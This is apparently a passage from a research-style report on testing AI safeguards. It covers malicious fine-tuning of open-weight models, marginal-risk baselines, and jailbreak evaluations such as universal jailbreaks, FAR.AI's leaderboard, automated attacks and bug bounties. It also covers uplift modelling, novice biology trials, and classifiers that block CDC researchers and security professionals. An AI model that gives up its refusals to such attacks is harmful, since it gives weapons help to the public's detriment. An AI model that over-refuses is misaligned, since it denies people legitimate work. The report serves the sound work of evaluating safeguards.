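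The second reason rests on an uneven comparison, since Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the rival open models. The same training would probably have raised the rivals' scores and made gpt-oss look like a smaller addition to what attackers already had, which would strengthen OpenAI's conclusion. But higher scores would also mean that the existing models were more dangerous than anyone had measured. And on the test with unpublished protocols, gpt-oss was clearly better than all three rivals even before malicious fine-tuning, so in that respect the release did advance what open models could do.

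### Marginal risk

OpenAI's second reason is a claim about marginal risk, the risk a new model adds over a baseline without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposed a framework for judging open models by their marginal risk.

In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) think it is generally sensible to judge a model's risk against that of competing models. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so nobody can reliably estimate a model's total risk, but evaluators can often tell whether one model is more dangerous than another. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding a new one may do little good, and the public loses any benefits it would have brought.

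Williams and colleagues are more doubtful about using competitors' models as the baseline, which at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks say or imply they may do. They were writing about companies that weaken their safeguards because a rival's are weaker, but their conditions also apply to open releases: attackers would have to know about the existing model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Switching may not be easy for everyone. gpt-oss-120b fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, so people who couldn't run a larger model of similar ability may be able to run this one. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they compared only test scores, not how easy each model was to run or fine-tune.

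A more basic objection is that small increases add up. Suppose experts score 54% on a test, the best open model scores 34%, and each new release scores four points higher than the last. Every developer could truthfully report a small marginal increase, and the fifth release would match the experts. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a slippery slope and notes that it is worse for open models, because nobody can withdraw the earlier releases that set the baseline.

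The usual remedy is a fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline such as 2023 technology with one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and recommends that developers state which they use. With the fixed baseline, the fifth developer in the example would have to report an increase of 20 points. An absolute danger threshold serves the same purpose, and Wallace and colleagues recommend considering one alongside marginal risk for this reason. The comparison with o3 therefore matters more to OpenAI's case than the comparison with DeepSeek, even though it is harder to verify.

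Open models have improved quickly since then. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues found that every model they had evaluated was meaningfully below High in cybersecurity. A year later, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that this beat GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity (Help Net Security, *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often*, 2026). GLM-5.3 did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on another test, ExploitBench, and neither score amounts to a High rating. But a developer that now used GLM-5.3 as its baseline could release an equally capable model and report no marginal risk.

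### Have later releases had the same test?

Some open-weight models have been partly tested for how dangerous someone could make them. In 2026 the American company Thinking Machines released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how it fine-tuned versions of both to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on weapons and cyberattack tasks. It found no new uplift, and the models remained comparable to existing open ones. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release.

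As described, Thinking Machines' testing covers the removal of refusals but not further training in biology or cybersecurity. Removing refusals may reveal much of the danger, as it did with gpt-oss in biology, but a developer can't know whether that is true of its own model without trying the further training too. Thinking Machines also bases its conclusion mainly on marginal risk, without an absolute threshold like OpenAI's. It does say that it isn't enough for a model not to advance the most dangerous abilities, and that it considered whether Inkling made existing ones easier to use.

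Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, a researcher at the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the two weeks as a safety evaluation with vetted security partners. Such partners can test what the model does for them, and the delay gives defenders time to patch their systems, but neither measures what an attacker could train the model to do.

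In the framework that Z.ai and Concordia AI jointly published in November 2026, Tse and colleagues call worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. They describe GLM-5.3's staged release as an example of good practice but don't say whether the model was tested this way.

DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss but presented no comparable evaluations, according to CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe*. They may have run some privately. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, notes that developers measure safety against their own standards and don't have to publish the results. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly.

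A standard would also have to specify how much effort developers must put into making the model dangerous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) agrees that a worst-case assessment requires malicious fine-tuning, but says it remains unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously. A developer that spends a day removing refusals and one that spends a million dollars on specialist training could both report adversarial fine-tuning tests. For the claim to mean much, they would have to publish the budget and skills they assumed an attacker would have, the kind of data they used, and how much the training raised the scores.

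### Fine-tuning services for closed models

Thinking Machines, which sells a fine-tuning service, considers letting customers train private copies of a model riskier than giving them ordinary API access but less risky than releasing the weights.

This access can be enough to undo safety training. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on ten examples was enough and cost less than $0.20. Tests of the model that ordinary users get can't reveal this, because the customer's copy has different weights. A developer also can't apply the result of a study like the one on gpt-oss to its closed models, because they may already have dangerous abilities that only their safeguards keep from users. An attacker would then only have to weaken the refusals, without giving the model specialist training.

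A fine-tuning provider can screen customers before giving them access, then check their data, the finished model and the requests they send it. It can also revoke access, which no one can do with downloaded weights. Checking the data isn't enough, because fine-tuning on harmless datasets can also weaken a model's refusals, as Tse and colleagues note. Thinking Machines gives customers more control than some other services do. It lets them choose both the data and how the model learns from it, so inspecting the data can't show everything they are teaching the model.

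A developer that offers fine-tuning therefore has to test the service as a customer would use it, with all monitoring switched on and with both harmful and harmless data. It should report how many harmful jobs its screening stopped and, separately, how the fine-tuned models behaved when a job got through. If it reports only the first figure, a reader can't tell whether a customer who got past the screening would have a slightly less cautious assistant or a fully unrestricted one.

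*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model on even the harmless answers of a well-safeguarded model can raise its hazardous ability. This weakens the claim in a safeguard argument that blocking harmful outputs keeps a model's dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them.

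## What must jailbreak testing show?

People who use a model through an API can't retrain it, so those seeking dangerous help have to get past its safeguards one request at a time. Developers use jailbreak tests to find out how hard that is.

The test has to cover everything an attacker would face, because developers can sell the same model with different levels of protection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable is on general release and has extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A test of the shared weights alone would give the same result for both products, so it couldn't show whether Fable's safeguards are good enough for general release.

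For Fable 5, an earlier version, Anthropic combined safety training with classifiers, access controls, and monitoring for misuse afterwards. According to HEAL Security, when a classifier flags a request in a high-risk field, the system passes it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A hazard benchmark run on Fable 5 without allowing for this would partly measure Opus 4.8.

The result can also depend on the tester's account. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. A tester with a clean account therefore faces weaker safeguards than one who has already been flagged. A real attacker might start with a clean account and be flagged later.

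A test of the whole system doesn't show which layer stopped the attacks. If one classifier blocks nearly all of them, the result may look excellent, but a single method of fooling that classifier would defeat the whole system. OpenAI gave AISI's testers several ways to look for such weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. They could use helpful-only models and prototypes of the safeguards, read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and have some protections switched off to test the others.

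### One answer, many answers, a finished task

Almost any model will occasionally give a harmful answer. Xander Davies, whose team at AISI has tested most leading developers' safeguards, is more concerned with universal jailbreaks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, his talk on this work, he describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe that consistently gets harmful, accurate information out of a model, so that a user can carry out a process that takes many requests.

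A universal jailbreak doesn't guarantee that an attacker can finish a project. Suppose the jailbreak works on 75% of requests in a field and the project needs ten answers. If the failures are independent and the attacker gets one try at each question, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.75^10, or about 6%. With three tries at each question, the chance is about 85%.

Account bans change this calculation. If each failed request has a one-in-five chance of getting the account banned, an attacker with a single account finishes the project only 52% of the time, however often they are willing to retry. The real success rate could be much higher or lower, because failures may cluster on the few questions that matter most and a banned attacker may open another account. Testers can measure it only by running the attack on complete projects with bans switched on.

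AISI experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including requests made to an agent over several turns, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

Whether a product stays on the market can depend on how broadly a jailbreak works. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government barred non-citizens from using it, reportedly because Amazon had found a jailbreak that let the model search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic couldn't separate citizens from other users, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow" and said other public models gave just as much help.

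There was no agreed scale for settling this, but Anthropic has since drafted one for cybersecurity. It rates how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use in an attack, and how easily attackers could find it. The ratings combine into a level from 0 to 4, each several times more serious than the last. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, released the first version of a common framework, according to Business Standard's *Explained*.

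On Anthropic's draft scale, a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond existing tools gets level 0, however broadly it works. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe then, but every scanner now detects the flaw. The rule is sensible for an old bug, but it also means that a jailbreak's rating can fall because a competitor has released an equally dangerous model, which is the problem with using competitors' models as the baseline for marginal risk.

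### What an attack success rate leaves out

Developers and testers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer. A model's rate can vary widely with the method of attack. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the technology company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models with 2,006 single prompts each. They also attacked the models in conversations, where the attacker could adapt to the model's replies.

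| Model | Success rate, single prompts | Success rate, conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |

A buyer who saw only the first column would think GPT-5.4 is about as safe as Claude Opus 4.5, and would rank Nova Lite far below Gemini 3 Pro. The two Grok rows differ in only one setting, so a safety case has to state which settings the testers used and whether customers can change them.

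These rates are a poor guide to the risk from weapons. In July, The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* repeated a Wall Street Journal report that Cisco's researchers had got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The article also gave success rates of 8% to 88%, the same range as in Cisco's May report, which covers harms of every kind, including hate speech and profanity. Conley and Chang also tested the models without the filters used in finished products, and for most categories of harm they made only about five multi-turn attacks per model. Their report therefore can't show how often an attacker would get help with a biological weapon from the products people use.

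Expert testers often report how long a jailbreak took instead. Davies says his team needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak some providers' latest models and about five hours for others. Developers have concentrated on certain kinds of misuse, so a jailbreak for other harmful requests may take only ten minutes, even on a model that looks robust in its developer's own report. AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Computer Weekly reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several model generations.

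This is real progress, but Davies's team had still broken every leading system it tested. A claim that no expert could find a universal jailbreak would probably be false, so a safety case needs to specify how much effort finding one would take, and for whom.

The time one kind of attacker needs to break a defence may be a poor guide to how well it resists another kind. People had spent over 3,700 hours attacking Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's defence system, and had found only one fully successful attack. In February 2026, AISI announced that an automated method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking had also broken it. The method needed no inside access and used only information about whether the system blocked each input. A developer who had treated 3,700 hours as the effort needed to break the system would have relied on a figure that applied only to human attackers.

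### AISI's five steps

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, is meant to prevent this kind of mismatch between a claim and its evidence. It asks developers to begin by stating what the safeguards must achieve. For example, if a usage policy prohibits using the model for cyberattacks, the matching requirement is that the safeguards must prevent such use. The requirement should also name the attackers the developer has in mind and any assumptions about them.

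The developer then lists the safeguards. Some stop a person who is using the system from getting harmful help, and others keep that person out altogether. The list should also include maintenance safeguards, which keep the rest effective as attackers learn. (Protection against theft of the weights is outside the scope.)

The next step is to gather evidence, which can include red-team attacks on the whole system or on single parts, fixed sets of test prompts, and automated attacks. AISI wants third parties to gather this evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. The developer also plans regular retests, since new jailbreaks can defeat safeguards that were adequate at release. Finally, the developer has to use the evidence and the retesting plan to argue that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to meet it. AISI sees value in outside reviewers criticising that argument,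 and in the developer publishing a version with sensitive details removed.

The requirement set in the opening step determines how to interpret the test results. Suppose an expert team finds a jailbreak in seven hours. If the requirement is to stop expert teams, the jailbreak shows that the requirement isn't met. But it might be compatible with a requirement to stop novices with a few days to spare, provided that novices can't get the method. Readers have to judge the requirement as well as the evidence, because the developer chooses the requirement and can easily meet a weak one.

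### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Developers mostly test their own safeguards in different ways, so their results are hard to compare. In July 2026, the non-profit FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison that used the same attacks on every model. The researchers assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

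The attacks had to draw out help with threats in five fields: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Each field had 72 harmful requests. Half were openly malicious. The other half, reviewed by outside experts, were technical requests for information with little legitimate use. To save money, Timm and colleagues first tried each attack on eight requests per field, then on 24 others if it had worked on at least half. Attacks that again worked on at least half were tried on all 72. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on over three quarters of the requests in at least one field.

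| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Total | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 2%. Both sets used the same building blocks, so the difference comes from one person's experience in choosing among them. The expert mostly exploited the same weak fields that random search had exposed, which suggests that developers can use a low-effort random search to find where to look, even if it badly underestimates how many attacks work.

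The dollar figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would pay. They also don't show differences between fields. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of a universal cyber jailbreak on Grok 4.5 at only $24. But in biology, Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks on that model, although the expert's attacks had produced ten on its predecessor, Grok 4.3. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. A safety case for one field shouldn't rely on evidence from another, and a new version of a model needs its own tests.

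### What finding none means

The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative than most clean results because the same attacks worked hundreds of times on Grok and Gemini, which served as positive controls. An attacker who relied on combinations of well-known techniques would probably have failed against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-July 2026.

An attacker needs only one universal jailbreak, and many could exist for those models despite the zeros. By the rule of three, no successes in 1,000 random attacks is compatible with a success rate of up to 0.3%. The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so about 300,000 universal jailbreaks could exist in that set alone.

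Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because running them on this scale would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models. The leaderboard therefore omits the methods most likely to break its top-ranked models. It also can't cover methods that attackers have kept private.

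FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in any field. But about two months earlier, AISI's experts had found a universal cyber jailbreak for the model within hours of starting, according to CybersecAsia. OpenAI may have strengthened the safeguards between the two tests. If it didn't, FAR.AI's method missed a weakness that skilled people could find quickly.

FAR.AI's automated grader could also have hidden some successes. Researchers checked 600 responses by hand and found that it had missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks, and about a third of those in biology. If it missed a third of every biology attack's successes, even an attack that worked on every request would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The misses can't be spread that evenly, since the grader flagged ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3. But 75% is still a very demanding threshold when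 the grader misses so many successes, so a developer citing a zero in biology should have people read a sample of the responses marked as failures.

A model with no universal jailbreak may still give harmful answers. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes automated attacks on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 using 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most of the attacks, but enough succeeded that, according to the study, the remaining weakness is larger than overall averages suggest. A few weeks later, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on either model. The results are compatible because some attacks can succeed even if no single method works across a field.

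FAR.AI presents its test as a minimum standard. The results are most useful when a model fails, because failure shows that low-effort public techniques are enough to break the system. If a model passes, the developer still has to test it against stronger attacks. Weak models also put people who never use them at risk, because an attacker blocked by one company can try another company's model. The public can therefore remain exposed even when a developer makes a good safety case for its own product.

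Public results for newer models are less detailed. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on Sol, so a model can evidently do well on the leaderboard while refusing far fewer than all such requests. Classifiers may have stopped many of the requests that Sol itself would have answered. In December, the security company Gray Swan launched a tracker that covers models as recent as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. It found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

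### Bug bounties

Developers also invite outsiders to break their safeguards and pay them for what they find. Anthropic reported that a bug bounty for Fable 5 had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, according to HEAL Security. Within days of the release, a well-known jailbreaker claimed to have got past the safeguards. Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Amazon's discovery came in the same week.

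Neither event proves the bounty result wrong, since both jailbreaks may have been too narrow to count as universal. But the 1,000-hour total alone doesn't show how thorough the testing was. Fifty people who each spend 20 hours may all try the same obvious ideas, while one team that spends 1,000 hours can build on what it learns. The developer should say how many people took part, how skilled they were, what it paid, and what counted as a success.

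The developer should also publish its rules for reporting jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describe agreements that stop researchers from publishing their findings, and companies that judge the severity of their own flaws and have a motive to play them down. Some jailbreaks may go unreported because looking for them can break the developer's terms of use. Gleave has an interest in better terms because he runs FAR.AI, which does this kind of testing, but the problem he describes would make a lack of reports less reassuring.

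Testing a repaired jailbreak must show that the repair works against more than the original attack. After the Amazon discovery, Anthropic said its new classifier blocked that exploit in more than 99% of cases, CybersecAsia reports. This shows that the repair works against the known attack. To show that it removed the underlying weakness, testers would have to try variations that the classifier's developers hadn't seen. For Astra, OpenAI both repeated the jailbreaks from earlier testing and ran new automated attacks.

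### Are the answers any use?

An attacker who gets an answer may still get a bad one, because some jailbreaks make a request so convoluted that the model answers worse than it normally would. StrongREJECT, a benchmark from 2024, therefore graded how useful the answers were as well as whether the model refused. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named this loss of quality and measured it on tasks with known right answers. Some attacks cut the model's usefulness by up to 91%, and an attack's success rate was a poor predictor of how good its answers would be. The loss was just as large in more capable models.

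That last finding no longer seems to hold. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who all work at Anthropic, tried 28 jailbreaks on five of the company's models. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers, whereas earlier studies had relied mainly on academic attacks. They tested each jailbreak with ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score on five science benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length.

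The loss was smaller when the model mainly had to recall facts. Across all the models, it averaged 12% on WMDP's biology questions and about 22% on difficult science questions that need more reasoning. It may be much larger on long tasks. In a preliminary experiment on one such task, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 lost 40% on average.

Better classifiers may not force attackers to use the jailbreaks that most damage the model's answers. Some complicated jailbreaks got past Anthropic's classifier more than half the time but reduced the model's ability by roughly a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, however, got past it on 92–100% of 25 harmful biology prompts and reduced Opus 4.6's scores by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases not count on jailbroken answers being worse.

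Developers should still measure how much each serious jailbreak degrades the model's answers. Because the ordinary model refuses harmful requests, they need to compare the jailbroken model's answers with those of a helpful-only version of the same model, given the same tasks and as much elicitation. They also need graders who can tell whether an answer is correct. FAR.AI's graders checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were accurate. Its results therefore count safeguard failures, and some of the answers may have been confidently wrong.

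### Blocking the wrong people

A system that refused every question about biology would pass every biological jailbreak test but be useless to biologists. The Next Web reports that during a hantavirus outbreak, Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the CDC, the US public health agency, who were working with information about pathogens. A jailbreak result therefore needs to be accompanied by the share of legitimate requests that the system refused.

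Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless counterpart and scores every model for risk and for needless refusals. A developer that lowers its model's risk score by raising its refusal score has only moved the threshold for refusing. OpenAI says that Astra improved on Sol in both respects, which is better evidence of more accurate safeguards than a lower risk score alone.

Anthropic moves the threshold deliberately. Its classifiers block a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests as a precaution, and the company made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. For now, it also blocks much of the ordinary work of security professionals, such as testing a client's network by breaking into it, because it can't reliably tell who is asking.

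Even an accurate classifier will mostly block innocent people if attackers are rare. Suppose ten in a million biology requests are malicious, and the classifier blocks 99% of those and 1% of the rest. It will block about ten malicious requests and 10,000 legitimate ones. The developer can't reasonably ban everyone whose request is blocked, so it has to wait for a pattern of suspicious requests, and an attacker can use that time. Testers who measure how quickly the developer bans a red team should also ask how many real researchers the same rule would ban.

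A developer can ease the conflict by checking customers' identities and relaxing the safeguards for verified researchers. The verified accounts then need their own jailbreak tests, including attempts by people using a borrowed, bought or stolen account.

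## How does the effort of an attack become an estimate of risk?

A developer learns from a jailbreak test how long it takes to get past a model's safeguards, but not whether that is long enough. Thirty hours might deter someone acting on a whim, but probably not someone prepared to spend a year on an attack. In their 2025 example safety case, Clymer and colleagues convert attack effort into an estimate of how much harm a model would add. They consider only novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

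### Measuring the cost of evasion

Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. Red-teamers then try to get the safeguarded model to fulfil them. They can reword a request, split it up, or start with the easiest ones. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unrestrained model would give). This produces a curve for each red-teamer, showing how many requests they had got the model to fulfil after a given time spent evading the safeguards.

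Account bans need a separate test, because a red team that kept losing its accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer leaves the accounts open, tells red-teamers when it would have banned them, and adds a penalty to their recorded time. To set the penalty, a second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Experts then adjust this time to account for illegal methods, which the team can't try.

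The developer also has to repair jailbreaks faster in the test than in real use, where its updates come every 24 hours. A red-teamer with a good jailbreak could finish the whole set of requests before the next update, but the experts in the example say a real novice would not benefit from more than three answers a day. During the test, the developer therefore runs the update after every three fulfilled requests or 24 hours, whichever comes first.

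Finally, the developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the time the red team spent. Clymer and colleagues think this extrapolation is difficult enough that developers should generally keep the test running rather than rely on it.

### From evasion time to risk

The next part of the method is an uplift model, which calculates how much the AI system adds to the risk. Experts estimate a novice's chance of success after a given amount of time, first without an AI model and then with the unrestrained model. They also estimate how long people would persist before giving up.

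The developer gets the curve for the safeguarded model by shifting the unrestrained one. If someone needs w months of work to reach a certain chance of success with the unrestrained model, and getting the same answers past the safeguards takes another e months, they reach that chance after w + e months:

p_safeguarded(w + e) = p_unrestrained(w).

The evasion time e usually grows with the number of requests, though a universal jailbreak could turn it into a one-off cost.

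For each situation (no model, the unrestrained model and the safeguarded model), the developer averages the chance of success over how long people persist. It multiplies the average by the expected number of attempts per year and the expected damage from a success. The uplift is the risk with the model minus the risk without it. (The paper's printed formula for the risk without a model uses the unrestrained model's success curve, apparently by mistake.)

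The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that 70% of the people who attempt some kind of harm persist for one month, 25% for three months and 5% for twelve, and that the safeguards delay each of them by two months.

| | Persist 1 month | Persist 3 months | Persist 12 months | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people | 70% | 25% | 5% | – |
| No model | 0% | 1% | 10% | 0.75% |
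| Unrestrained model | 1% | 5% | 20% | 2.95% |
| Safeguarded model | 0% | 1% | 19% | 1.2% |

Without a model, the average is 0.70 × 0% + 0.25 × 1% + 0.05 × 10%, or 0.75%. The unrestrained model adds 2.2 percentage points to this, and the safeguarded model adds 0.45, so the safeguards remove about four fifths of the uplift. People who persist for one month give up before they get past the safeguards. Those who persist for three months have one left to use the model, and do no better than without it. All the remaining uplift comes from people who persist for a year.

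The result therefore depends heavily on how many such people there are. If they made up 10% of attempts instead of 5%, the remaining uplift would double to 0.9 points, even with the same red-team results.

With ten attempts a year, an uplift of 0.45 percentage points means one additional success about every 22 years, compared with one every four or five years for the unrestrained model. Even the lower rate far exceeds the objective in the safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues, which allows less than a one-in-ten-million chance of a disaster per year. At ten attempts a year, the model would meet that objective only if it added less than a millionth of a percentage point to each attempt's chance of success. No feasible trial could measure so small a difference, so a developer with that objective would have to argue that attempts are extremely rare or almost always fail for other reasons.

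Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They admit that some are false but say that developers can make all of them conservative. One assumption is that the number of attempts is fixed. However, more people might try if an AI model could help them. If the model's release raised the number of attempts from ten a year to twelve, the expected number of additional successes in the example would rise by about half, from 0.045 to 0.069 a year.

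Another is that novices keep making the same requests however long evasion takes. If evading the safeguards takes two and a half months, people who persist for three months would have only two weeks left, and the formula could give them a lower chance of success than the 1% they had without AI. The calculation would then imply that the safeguards make an attack harder than if the model didn't exist. A cautious developer should assume that attackers would use whichever method gives them the better chance, with the model or without it.

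### Trials with real novices

Red teams can supply the evasion times. For cyberattacks, decades of incident records can help with some of the other inputs. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), biology has no comparable record, so estimates there will probably depend more on experts' reasoning about attacks that have never happened. Researchers can, however, measure part of the success curve with a human uplift trial, which compares people who have access to AI models with people who don't.

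In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on computer-based problems from eight biology benchmarks. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47 with scientific and programming backgrounds did longer coding tasks, each either with models or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

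Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose about 3.4-fold. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult laboratory troubleshooting questions, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts using the internet scored 22.2%. The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them.

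Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it would include anyone who simply didn't mention refusals. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2025 trials found notable uplift in tasks related to acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to its decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. But some earlier uplift studies used only eight to ten people.

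*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were off, so the trial came fairly close to testing unrestrained models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks without instructions or human help. Three of these, the core tasks, represent the main steps in producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants worked with a harmless virus that can't reproduce by itself.

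The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in. The rates in the table come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial.

| Task | Completed with internet only | Completed with internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
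| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% |

Four of the 77 people with models completed all the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them. The models still seem to have helped with some of the work. People who had them got further at almost every intermediate step, and those who succeeded at growing cells needed fewer attempts. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

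### Did benchmark scores predict the laboratory results?

Models of that generation already scored like experts on benchmarks. In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, writes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. It would have been badly wrong to infer from this that novices with o3 would work like virologists. The gain that Zhang and colleagues found on screen didn't carry over to finishing the core tasks either.

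The trial is only weak evidence against a moderate effect, though it is decent evidence against a very large one. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of people without models and 40.4% of those with them would complete the core tasks. So few did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Finding no significant difference is therefore about 3.5 times as likely if the models had no effect as if they tripled the odds, but only 1.5 times as likely as if they doubled them.

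Hong and colleagues suggest that novices couldn't recognise wrong answers or ask good follow-up questions. Two fifths of the novices who had models never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, said the models also often gave quick answers that looked plausible but were wrong, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

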